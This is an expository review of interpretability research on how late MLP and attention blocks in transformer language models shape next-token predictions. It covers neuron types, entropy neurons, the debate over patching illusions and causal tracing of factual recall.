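Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the prediction at each layer with the final one. They measured the KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. The predictions began to converge at about the depth where the updates shrank and the cosine changed sign. The researchers conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the distribution over the next token.

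Skipping a layer removes both its attention and its MLP, so it can't show how much each contributes to this refinement. The timing also varies between models. Qwen 3 8B and 14B behaved much like Llama, though the effect was less pronounced. In Qwen 3 32B, each early layer depended little on what the layers before it had computed at previous tokens, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Attention can therefore be important well past the middle of a network.

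### Longer MLP outputs in the last layers

The renewed growth at the end of the network has been easier to attribute. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the length of MLP outputs rose towards the final layers in all 16 models they measured. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families and had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues connect the rise with MLP neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. These neurons become common at this depth.

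Their measure is absolute length, and the stream grows too. If an MLP output grew from 10 to 20 while the stream grew from 100 to 400, the output's size relative to the stream would halve. The relative measurements in Llama 3.1 are therefore stronger evidence that the last few layers move the stream more. Both studies show the balance shifting towards the MLP, but Csordás and colleagues point out that attention declines only slightly and gradually compared with the MLP in the work of Lad and colleagues, while it drops sharply in their own measurements.

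Lad and colleagues also tested whether late layers sharpen an existing prediction. They made a model run five consecutive layers twice each. The final distribution was more concentrated on a few tokens when the repeated layers came from the second half of the model than when they came from the first half or when no layers were repeated. This would be expected if late layers push the stream further in a direction it has already taken. The experiment again repeats whole layers, so attention may contribute to the sharpening.

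### Opposite effects on effective rank

Length and cosine describe one position at a time. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looked at how the vectors at all positions of a prompt vary together. The method subtracts their average, computes the covariance between positions and finds its eigenvalues, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th eigenvalue in the total, the effective rank is

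exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. A low value means a few directions account for most of the differences between tokens.

Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval roughly 1 to 11%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (roughly 2 to 13%). The signs were the same for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. The state "after attention" is somewhat artificial for Pythia, because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel and the MLP never receives that state as input.

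The more serious limitation for this question is that Eliasof reports these figures for the layer where effective rank is lowest, which in Qwen2.5-7B is only about 11% of the way through the network. From this minimum to the last layer, effective rank rose again in all 14 models in the wider study, by about 23 on average. The figures for the two blocks don't cover this rise, so they don't show that late MLPs compress the representation or that late attention expands it.

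### How the rest of the layer weakens the MLP's effect

A large change inside an MLP may also shrink before the next block can use it. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2024) studies how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position. Attention mixes information from these tokens before the MLP, whose nonlinearity can then amplify some tokens' contributions more than others.

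They split the MLP's input into one vector per token and traced each through the nonlinearity with integrated gradients, which divides a function's output among its inputs. The lengths of the resulting vectors form a map of how much each token contributes at each position. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the MLP. It averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in the smallest GPT-2. Most of this change disappeared once they included the addition to the residual stream and the normalisation that follows.

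Length explains part of the loss. In most layers, the stream was more than twice as long as the MLP output added to it. By the formula above, such an update can turn the stream by no more than 30°, so the old mixture of tokens still dominates.

The rest comes from the learned gain in the normalisation. MLP outputs had extreme values in a few coordinates, where the gain tended to be small. When the researchers left out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gain, the MLP's measured effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. Much of the MLP's effect on the mixture thus depended on coordinates that the gain then suppresses.

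In BERT, the residual stream diluted the MLP's effect less in layers 10 and 11 of 12, where the MLP also changed the mixture strongly, while in GPT-2 the dilution was weaker in the earlier layers. Kobayashi and colleagues do not establish the cause of this difference. One possible reason is that BERT is a post-norm model, so a late update of a given length still changes the representation as much as an early one.

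Despite these results, GPT-2's residual stream keeps the MLP's full update for later blocks and the readout, because GPT-2 is a pre-norm model. The measure tracks which tokens contribute to a vector rather than what the vector encodes, so an MLP that replaced one answer with another without changing the mixture of source tokens would score zero.

### Why size is a poor guide to importance

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that direction matters more than length in late layers. They ran 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is" through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over all prompts for which a model predicted the same month. They then moved the stream on one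 prompt towards the average for a different month.

Changing the residual stream in roughly the last third of the layers shifted the prediction towards the new month. This still worked when only the stream's direction changed and its length stayed the same. Changing only the length, to match the average for the new month, had no effect at any layer.

Haim and McNamee explain this by noting that the output map is linear, so lengthening a vector multiplies all logits by the same factor. That changes the model's confidence but not the order of the candidates. In models that normalise the stream before the output map, the length of the final stream doesn't affect confidence either. The experiment used a single task with twelve possible answers, but the argument about the output map applies more widely.

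Turning the stream isn't enough to change the answer either, because most directions don't affect the gap between the leading candidates. Suppose the stream is (100, 0, −0.5), and the sign of the third coordinate determines which of two words leads, with a negative value favouring the first. One block adds (0, 40, 0). This update has a relative size of 0.4 and turns the stream by 22°, but the first word still leads, by a margin 7% smaller because the stream is now longer. Another block adds (0, 0, 1). This update has a relative size of 0.01 and turns the stream by about half a degree, but the second word now leads. The cosine is close to zero for both updates, so it can't be used to tell which one changes the answer.

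## What late MLP blocks write from their expansion states

Direction matters more than length in late layers, so a late MLP's influence on the prediction depends on which directions it can write. Researchers can read these directions from the model's weights, because every MLP output is a combination of the columns of W₂.

### One fixed vector per neuron

Let nᵢ be entry i of the expansion state and wᵢ the matching column of W₂. The MLP output is then

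m = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

with one term for each entry, plus a constant vector in models that have a bias. Each entry is a neuron, nᵢ is its activation and wᵢ is its output vector. The output vectors stay fixed after training, so only the activations vary from token to token. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same sum for gated MLPs, which differ only in how they compute nᵢ.

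*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes both MLP and attention blocks as a weighted sum of "values". In an MLP the values are parameters, whereas an attention head computes its values from the residual stream at the positions it attends to. A late MLP can therefore write a vector for a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, while a head can only write a transformed version of what those positions already contain.

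Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the output map gives the amount that one unit of the neuron's activation adds to each token's logit, if the final normalisation stays fixed. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the normalisation divides by 1, and a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −1, 0.5).

| Token | Row of the output map | Logit change per unit of activation | Logit change at activation 2 |
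|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, 1) | +1.5 | +3 |
| Rome | (2, 1, 1) | +0.5 | +1 |
| the | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| banana | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −2 |

At an activation of 2, the neuron widens the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" by 2 logits and the gap between "Paris" and "banana" by 5. An activation of −2 would have the opposite effect. Negative activations hardly matter in GPT-2, whose nonlinearity never goes below about −0.17. But in a gated MLP, the second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can raise the logits of a group of tokens in one context and lower them in another.

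The projection gives only the direct effect. For a neuron in the last layer, that is nearly the whole effect, since only the normalisation follows. Earlier neurons can also act through later blocks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 medium that increases the attention a head in the next layer pays to the first token of the text. In most heads, the first token contributes a very short vector (in the median head, 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens), so a head that attends only to that token writes almost nothing. The neuron therefore reduces the head's output, an effect that the neuron's projection onto the vocabulary does not show.

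### From key-value memories to learned features

The idea that each neuron stores something readable goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Each row of W₁ is a "key", the activation measures how well the input matches it, and the neuron's output vector is the "value" that the match retrieves. The main difference from earlier neural memories is that an MLP doesn't put the match scores through a softmax, so its activations need not sum to one and many memories can be strongly active at once. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. For example, a key might match phrases about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and its value might make "Paris" more likely. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues extended this, claiming that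 MLPs build predictions by promoting concepts, meaning groups of related tokens.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. Researchers therefore began to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Ye and colleagues tested whether these features are easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons, using a standard set of benchmarks and all layers of five models. In one test, a classifier used a few features or neurons to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, it reached 85% with the autoencoder's features and 83% with the neurons. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 88% with either. The neurons did better on a measure of redundancy, because the autoencoders more often split a simple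 concept across several features.

These results show that neurons are a reasonable unit of analysis, but they are weaker evidence that neurons store readable knowledge. A model with random weights scored 80% and 84% on the same classification test, so the score depends little on what the model has learned. When Ye and colleagues set all but the ten largest activations at each token to zero, the remaining sum explained 16% of the variance of the MLP output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. Most of what these MLPs write thus comes from many neurons together, and a clear label for one neuron explains little of the output.

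### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by the shape of their effects on the vocabulary. For each neuron, they computed the cosine z between its output vector and every token's row of the output map. With μ as the mean of these values and σ as their standard deviation,

skew = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the other tokens' values are close together. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Skew is positive when the extreme values lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it. Suppose a neuron has z = 0.5 for 100 of 10,000 tokens and z = 0 for the others. Its kurtosis is 98 and its skew is 9.8. If z is −0.5 for those 100 tokens instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −9.8.

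Prediction neurons, which have high kurtosis and positive skew, raise the logits of a small set of related tokens. One in GPT-2 medium does this for the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly serve as years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and one of them lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two large groups, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of the others. Gurnee and colleagues can't identify partition neurons by kurtosis, so they look for high variance.

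Gurnee and colleagues applied the measures to five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which might have produced the pattern, but five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern while using separate matrices. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the 2022 claim, concluding that late MLPs build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them.

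Neurons can also suppress correct tokens. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several imperfect neurons, some raising the logits and others lowering them, give a better-calibrated estimate than one. This may also explain why the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model.

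The classification uses only weights, so it doesn't show how often or how strongly a neuron is active. In gated models it may not even show whether a neuron raises or lowers its tokens, since that depends on the sign of the activation. Large numbers of specialised neurons in late layers also don't mean that those neurons matter most. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examines neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. In late layers, almost all of these universal neurons belong to the vocabulary-writing types. Universal neurons became more common during training, especially in deeper layers, but zeroing their outputs suggested that the ones in early layers were particularly important to the final prediction, though zero ablation can exaggerate such differences.

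### A four-stage account of depth

Lad and colleagues used neuron counts to divide the network into four stages. In the first, which they call detokenization, attention combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the middle layers work out properties such as a word's meaning in context. A linear probe that judged whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences was most accurate around the middle of the network. At that depth, the logit lens still gave a prediction spread over many tokens, so the information was present but had not yet narrowed the prediction.

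The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins near the midpoint of the network. The share of prediction neurons rises until about 85% of the way through, and the logit-lens prediction approaches the final one fastest while this share is rising. In roughly the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become less common and suppression neurons outnumber them. Lad and colleagues call this last stage residual sharpening and take the larger norms of MLP outputs at the end of the network as further evidence for it.

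The proportions of prediction and suppression neurons differ widely between models. In the best-performing Phi models, prediction neurons made up as much as about 15% of a layer and suppression neurons as much as about 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than later Phi models, and its logit-lens prediction approached the final one more gradually. This fits the idea that these neurons drive the convergence, but differences in training could affect both the number of prediction neurons and how gradually the predictions converge.

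To test whether neurons work in groups, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The probes used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, on 24-token contexts balanced between the two answers. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which predicted the ending about as well as the model itself. Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained for this one yes-or-no question. The result shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but not that the model adds up their outputs as the probes do.

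The layer-repetition experiment described earlier tests sharpening more directly because it changes how the model runs. Repeating layers at about 80 to 90% of depth concentrated the final distribution and also improved scores on downstream benchmarks, so the extra passes did more than make the model overconfident.

Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. They also counted vocabulary effects only for MLP neurons, which limits the comparison with attention. Attention heads can also raise or suppress tokens, as GPT-2's name-copying heads and the heads that oppose them do. Without a similar count for heads, the four-stage account shows that late MLPs are well suited to adjusting the prediction, but not that they adjust it more than attention does.

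### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Some last-layer neurons have long output vectors but hardly affect any token's logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in GPT-2 medium whose effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model, even though its weights were among the largest. A neuron that keeps such large weights despite weight decay probably does something useful.

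Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how these "entropy neurons" work. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so high entropy means low confidence. The output map of GPT-2 small shrinks about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions almost to zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Their outputs barely change the logits directly, but they make the stream vector longer. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, which moves all the logits closer together.

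Suppose there are only two candidates, and one leads the other by 12 before normalisation. If the normalisation divides by 3, the gap in logits is 4 and the leader has a probability of 98%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector that the output map sends to zero. If this vector is at right angles to the stream and about 1.7 times as long, the stream doubles in length. The normalisation now divides by 6, so the gap falls to 2 and the leader's probability falls to 88%, but the order of the candidates stays the same.

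In this example, the update turns the stream by 60°, which is a very large rewrite by a geometric measure. Direct logit attribution, with the normalisation held fixed, would give it a score of zero. Ablation would show a change in confidence, but a study that checked only the top answer would miss it. The confidence changes because the update adds length only in directions to which the output map is almost insensitive, whereas stretching the whole stream would have left the confidence unchanged.

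Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism in GPT-2 small by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, the model's loss changed by about the same amount either way. For six entropy neurons, fixing the normalisation removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found similar neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama 2 families with up to 7 billion parameters.

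One of these neurons reduces overconfidence in GPT-2 small. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It also had the largest effect of the entropy neurons tested on repeated text, where the next token is easy to guess. When the researchers showed the model the same 100 tokens twice, capping the neuron's activation at its first-pass average reduced the entropy of the second-pass predictions by up to 70%.

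The neuron in the last MLP changes the model's confidence, but it depends on attention heads several layers earlier to detect repetition. These induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one of them to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell sharply, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on text without repetition.

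Other neurons, called token frequency neurons, regulate confidence by directly raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. One in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. The model otherwise predicts these tokens too often, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies.

### When patching the expansion state misleads

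Reading weights shows what a neuron could do. To find out what an MLP does on a given task, researchers often patch part of its expansion state, but the state's extra width can make the results misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch along a single direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

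Let s_A and s_B be the expansion states on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v replaces only the part of s_B that lies along v:

patched s_B = s_B + (v·s_A − v·s_B) v

In GPT-2 small, W₂ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Let n be one of them, also of length 1, and suppose the two prompts' states differ along it by δ = n·s_A − n·s_B. Patching along n alone has no effect because W₂n = 0.

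W₂ also has full rank, so it can produce every direction in the residual stream. For any direction that would change the answer, some direction u in the expansion state therefore maps onto it under W₂. If u has length 1 and is orthogonal to n, and the prompts do not differ along u, then a patch along u alone also has no effect, because it replaces a value with the same value.

Now patch along the combination v = (n + u)/√2. The two prompts differ along v by δ/√2, so the patch adds (δ/√2)v to the expansion state. The MLP output changes by

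(δ/√2) W₂v = (δ/2)(W₂n + W₂u) = (δ/2) W₂u

The patch measures the difference between the two runs along n, which has no effect on the model's output, and writes a change of that size along u, which the model wasn't using. This moves the output in the chosen direction even though the MLP carried no such signal in either run.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the third carries the signal. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give if the patch had changed the third entry from 1 to 5, but the patch left that entry unchanged.

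They then looked for the effect in the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small uses the order of two names to choose which one to predict. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a desired way. They trained one direction in the expansion state of layer 8 (counting from 0), whose MLP contributes little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the patch removed the correct name's lead over the other name.

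| Patch | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion state, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Expansion state, learned direction without the part W₂ maps to zero | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Expansion state, whole | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without the part the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
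| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the learned direction's effect in the expansion state came from the part that W₂ maps to zero, and patching the whole state slightly favored the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results, as expected if the model uses the direction.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever an MLP lies between a component that writes a feature to the stream and a later one that reads it. Full rank guarantees a suitable u. A suitable n probably exists too, because the MLP's input contains the feature and its nonlinearity roughly preserves the separation between the two kinds of prompt. The MLP's learned weights hardly matter. After replacing them with random ones, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect. Gated MLPs have the same problem, because one 2.7 times as wide as the stream still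 maps about 63% of its dimensions to zero.

The same reasoning applies to editing weights. Makelov and colleagues show that if patching one direction of the expansion state changes a fact, there is an edit to W₂ that changes it in nearly the same way. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Is the direction really an illusion?

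Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, pointing out that the test also fails a direction everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third hidden entry carries the signal, but the direction (0, 0, 1) lies partly in the space that the output weights map to zero. After removing that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that real representations will often overlap with directions that later weights ignore, so the overlap isn't evidence of an illusion.

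The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. With that rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the accepted direction passes, but so does the misleading one. The network has only one output, so all directions become parallel once their ineffective parts are removed. The example is too small for this test to separate real directions from misleading ones, and the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger.

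Wu and colleagues dispute that evidence too. The learned direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large fall in the lead can mean little when the lead is small. For example, if the correct name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so three effects of this size would together flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

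Both sides agree that the information about name order comes from attention rather than this MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in layer 8, patches flipped about 48% of predictions at the attention output and almost none at the MLP output. The two sides disagree about what to call a direction in the MLP that can reproduce the effect of that information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in a great many MLPs and because random weights produce the same result.

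*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves an approximate sum rule for patches. If one divides a state into components at right angles to each other, patches each component separately and sums the results, the total roughly equals the effect of a single patch to the entire state. In GPT-2, the learned direction scored 46.7% and the whole expansion state −8%, so the rest of the state must have had an effect of roughly −55 percentage points. We should expect a learned direction to exceed the whole state in this way when its training objective rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend patching the whole state first and using the result as the reference for any learned direction.

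Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches there and chooses subspaces for their statistical independence instead of their effect on the output. But searching in the residual stream is not enough by itself. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained slightly more flexible patches in the residual stream of Pythia-1B and made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so the patch must have joined two unrelated directions.

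In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a similar patch for a more plausible feature, the carried one in two-digit addition. Patching it changed the tens digit as expected, but removing the two dimensions the patch used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They treat this as strong but incomplete evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions for addition, and note that self-repair could hide some of the damage.

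## What late attention outputs write

Researchers have studied late attention outputs most closely in factual recall, where the answer depends on a subject named earlier in the prompt.

### A sum over heads and positions

Adding up the heads of one layer gives the attention output at position i:

aᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ Wʰ

Here αᵢⱼʰ is the weight head h gives to position j, xⱼ is the normalised stream at that position on entry to the layer, and Wʰ is the product of the head's two matrices, W_V W_O. With 32 heads and a 20-token prompt, the attention output at the last token is a sum of 640 vectors, one for each pair of head and source token. Direct logit attribution can show how much each vector adds to a token's logit. In a vision model with a class token, the same sum runs over image patches.

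Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's attention weights determine where it reads from, while Wʰ separately determines what it takes from each source and in which direction it writes the result.

A head can produce a word that isn't in the prompt, even though it only transforms its sources linearly once the attention weights are set. Suppose the residual stream at "Bryant" in "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" is roughly the sum of three directions, for basketball, the Lakers and the United States. If Wʰ maps the first direction to the output direction for "basketball" and the other two to zero, the head writes only "basketball". At a physicist's name, the stream would contain no sport direction, so the same head would write almost nothing.

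The separate terms can also be more informative than their sum. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise which relation, such as "child of", connects two entities in a text. They probed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, just before the model wrote the second entity. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes reached 90 to 91% accuracy when the heads' outputs were kept separate and 75 to 87% with the undivided attention features. Part of the gain may come from having more features to select from. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only what each head took from the last token of the first entity, so much of the information about the relation came from other positions.

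### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find the states that matter when a model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, three times on each prompt. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (here, "The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. The third repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state to its normal value, to see how much of the answer's probability came back. This is denoising, as described earlier, and it measures a total effect.

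Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this "early site", the effect of MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at a "late site", in the last layers at the prompt's final token. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject and add them to the stream, and that attention in high layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token.

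Another test supported the MLPs' role at the early site. The researchers restored a state as before but held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those layers work through the MLPs above them. Holding attention outputs at their noisy values had no comparable effect.

The late site is weaker evidence about how attention and MLPs divide the work. The experiment adds noise only to the subject's tokens, and only attention can move information from those tokens to the last one, so some attention outputs had to matter. The experiment can't show whether attention supplies a finished answer or information that a later MLP must still process.

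Later studies broadly confirmed the two sites, but not always that MLPs act at the subject and attention at the last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found this pattern in GPT-J, although the model's earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the subject. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested, with attention and MLP blocks active at each.

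The largest exception concerns the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Holding those attention layers at their noisy values changed little, which conflicts with the tracing result. When the researchers then zeroed five layers at a time, attention again mattered more, although zeroing can exaggerate a block's importance.

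### Extracting one attribute from many

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what attention carries to the last token, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It describes three steps in factual recall.

The model first adds information about the subject to the representation at the subject's last token. The researchers took the 50 highest-scoring words under the logit lens at that position and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

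Attention then brings information about the relation ("plays the sport of") to the last token, and in later layers it brings information from the subject. Geva and colleagues established this order by setting selected attention weights to zero over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the path from the subject to the last token in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the path from the other tokens in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45%.

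In the last step, attention extracts the requested attribute. The researchers projected each block's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and counted an "extraction" whenever the highest-scoring word matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output produced an extraction for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the rate for attention fell to 30.2%.

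Extraction does more than pass on the subject's top-ranked token. The attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject's own stream, but first in the attention output. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment, since its rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave attention the subject's state from an early layer.

The heads' weights also contained some of the facts. For 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, applying at least one head's matrix Wʰ to a token of the subject's name put the attribute among the ten highest-scoring words. In GPT-2 XL, about 150 heads did this, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48, so "late" here means almost the whole upper half. The check is approximate because it applies Wʰ to plain token embeddings, which differ from the states a head receives in a real prompt.

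Heads sometimes write the subject of the prompt rather than the answer. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied prompts that ask GPT-2 small for a country's capital. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, attended mainly to the country and wrote its name at the last position. The model still had to convert the country into its capital, though part of that conversion happened within a head.

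### Adding up partial evidence

Recording only the highest-scoring word misses blocks that support the answer without ranking it first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda looked for such partial contributions in Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023). They split each head's direct effect by source token and compared the right answer with other facts about the same subject and with other possible answers to the same kind of question.

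They found three kinds of head. Subject heads read from the subject and write facts about it, often whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. For example, a head that writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads read from words such as "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, but not the right one in particular. Mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation words. The MLPs at the last token resembled relation heads. Their summed output raised the logits of many answers of the requested kind, but raised the right answer less than the alternatives, and hardly varied with the subject.

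The following invented numbers show how these contributions combine for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Component | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Relation head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Last-token MLPs | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

No single component ranks Italy above every other answer, but their sum does. How much each component appears to contribute depends on which answer Italy is compared with. Italy leads Spain by 2 logits, all from the subject head. It leads Rome by 3, of which 2 come from the MLPs and none from the subject head. A study that compares only answers of the same kind, such as two countries, will therefore attribute the lead to late attention and almost none of it to late MLPs, even if the MLPs are why the model names a country at all.

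The example also shows how Geva and colleagues could find more extraction by attention. If the two heads are in the same layer, their combined output ranks Italy first and counts as an extraction. The MLP output ranks Italy and Spain equally, so it might not count as one.

Chughtai and colleagues summed the MLP outputs of all layers, so the pattern they found for MLPs may not hold for late layers alone. They used a small, handwritten set of facts and measured only direct effects. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

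### Many routes to the same fact

In the early accounts, MLPs complete the subject's state and attention then reads it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested this on 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the subject's state without changing the answer. The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

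They then searched for a smallest sufficient set of layers. At the subject's position, every layer outside the set received the state from a prompt about a different subject. The sets contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. In Llama, 33% of the sets had gaps of at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a different sufficient set for about 80% of facts in each model. These alternatives ended around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen.

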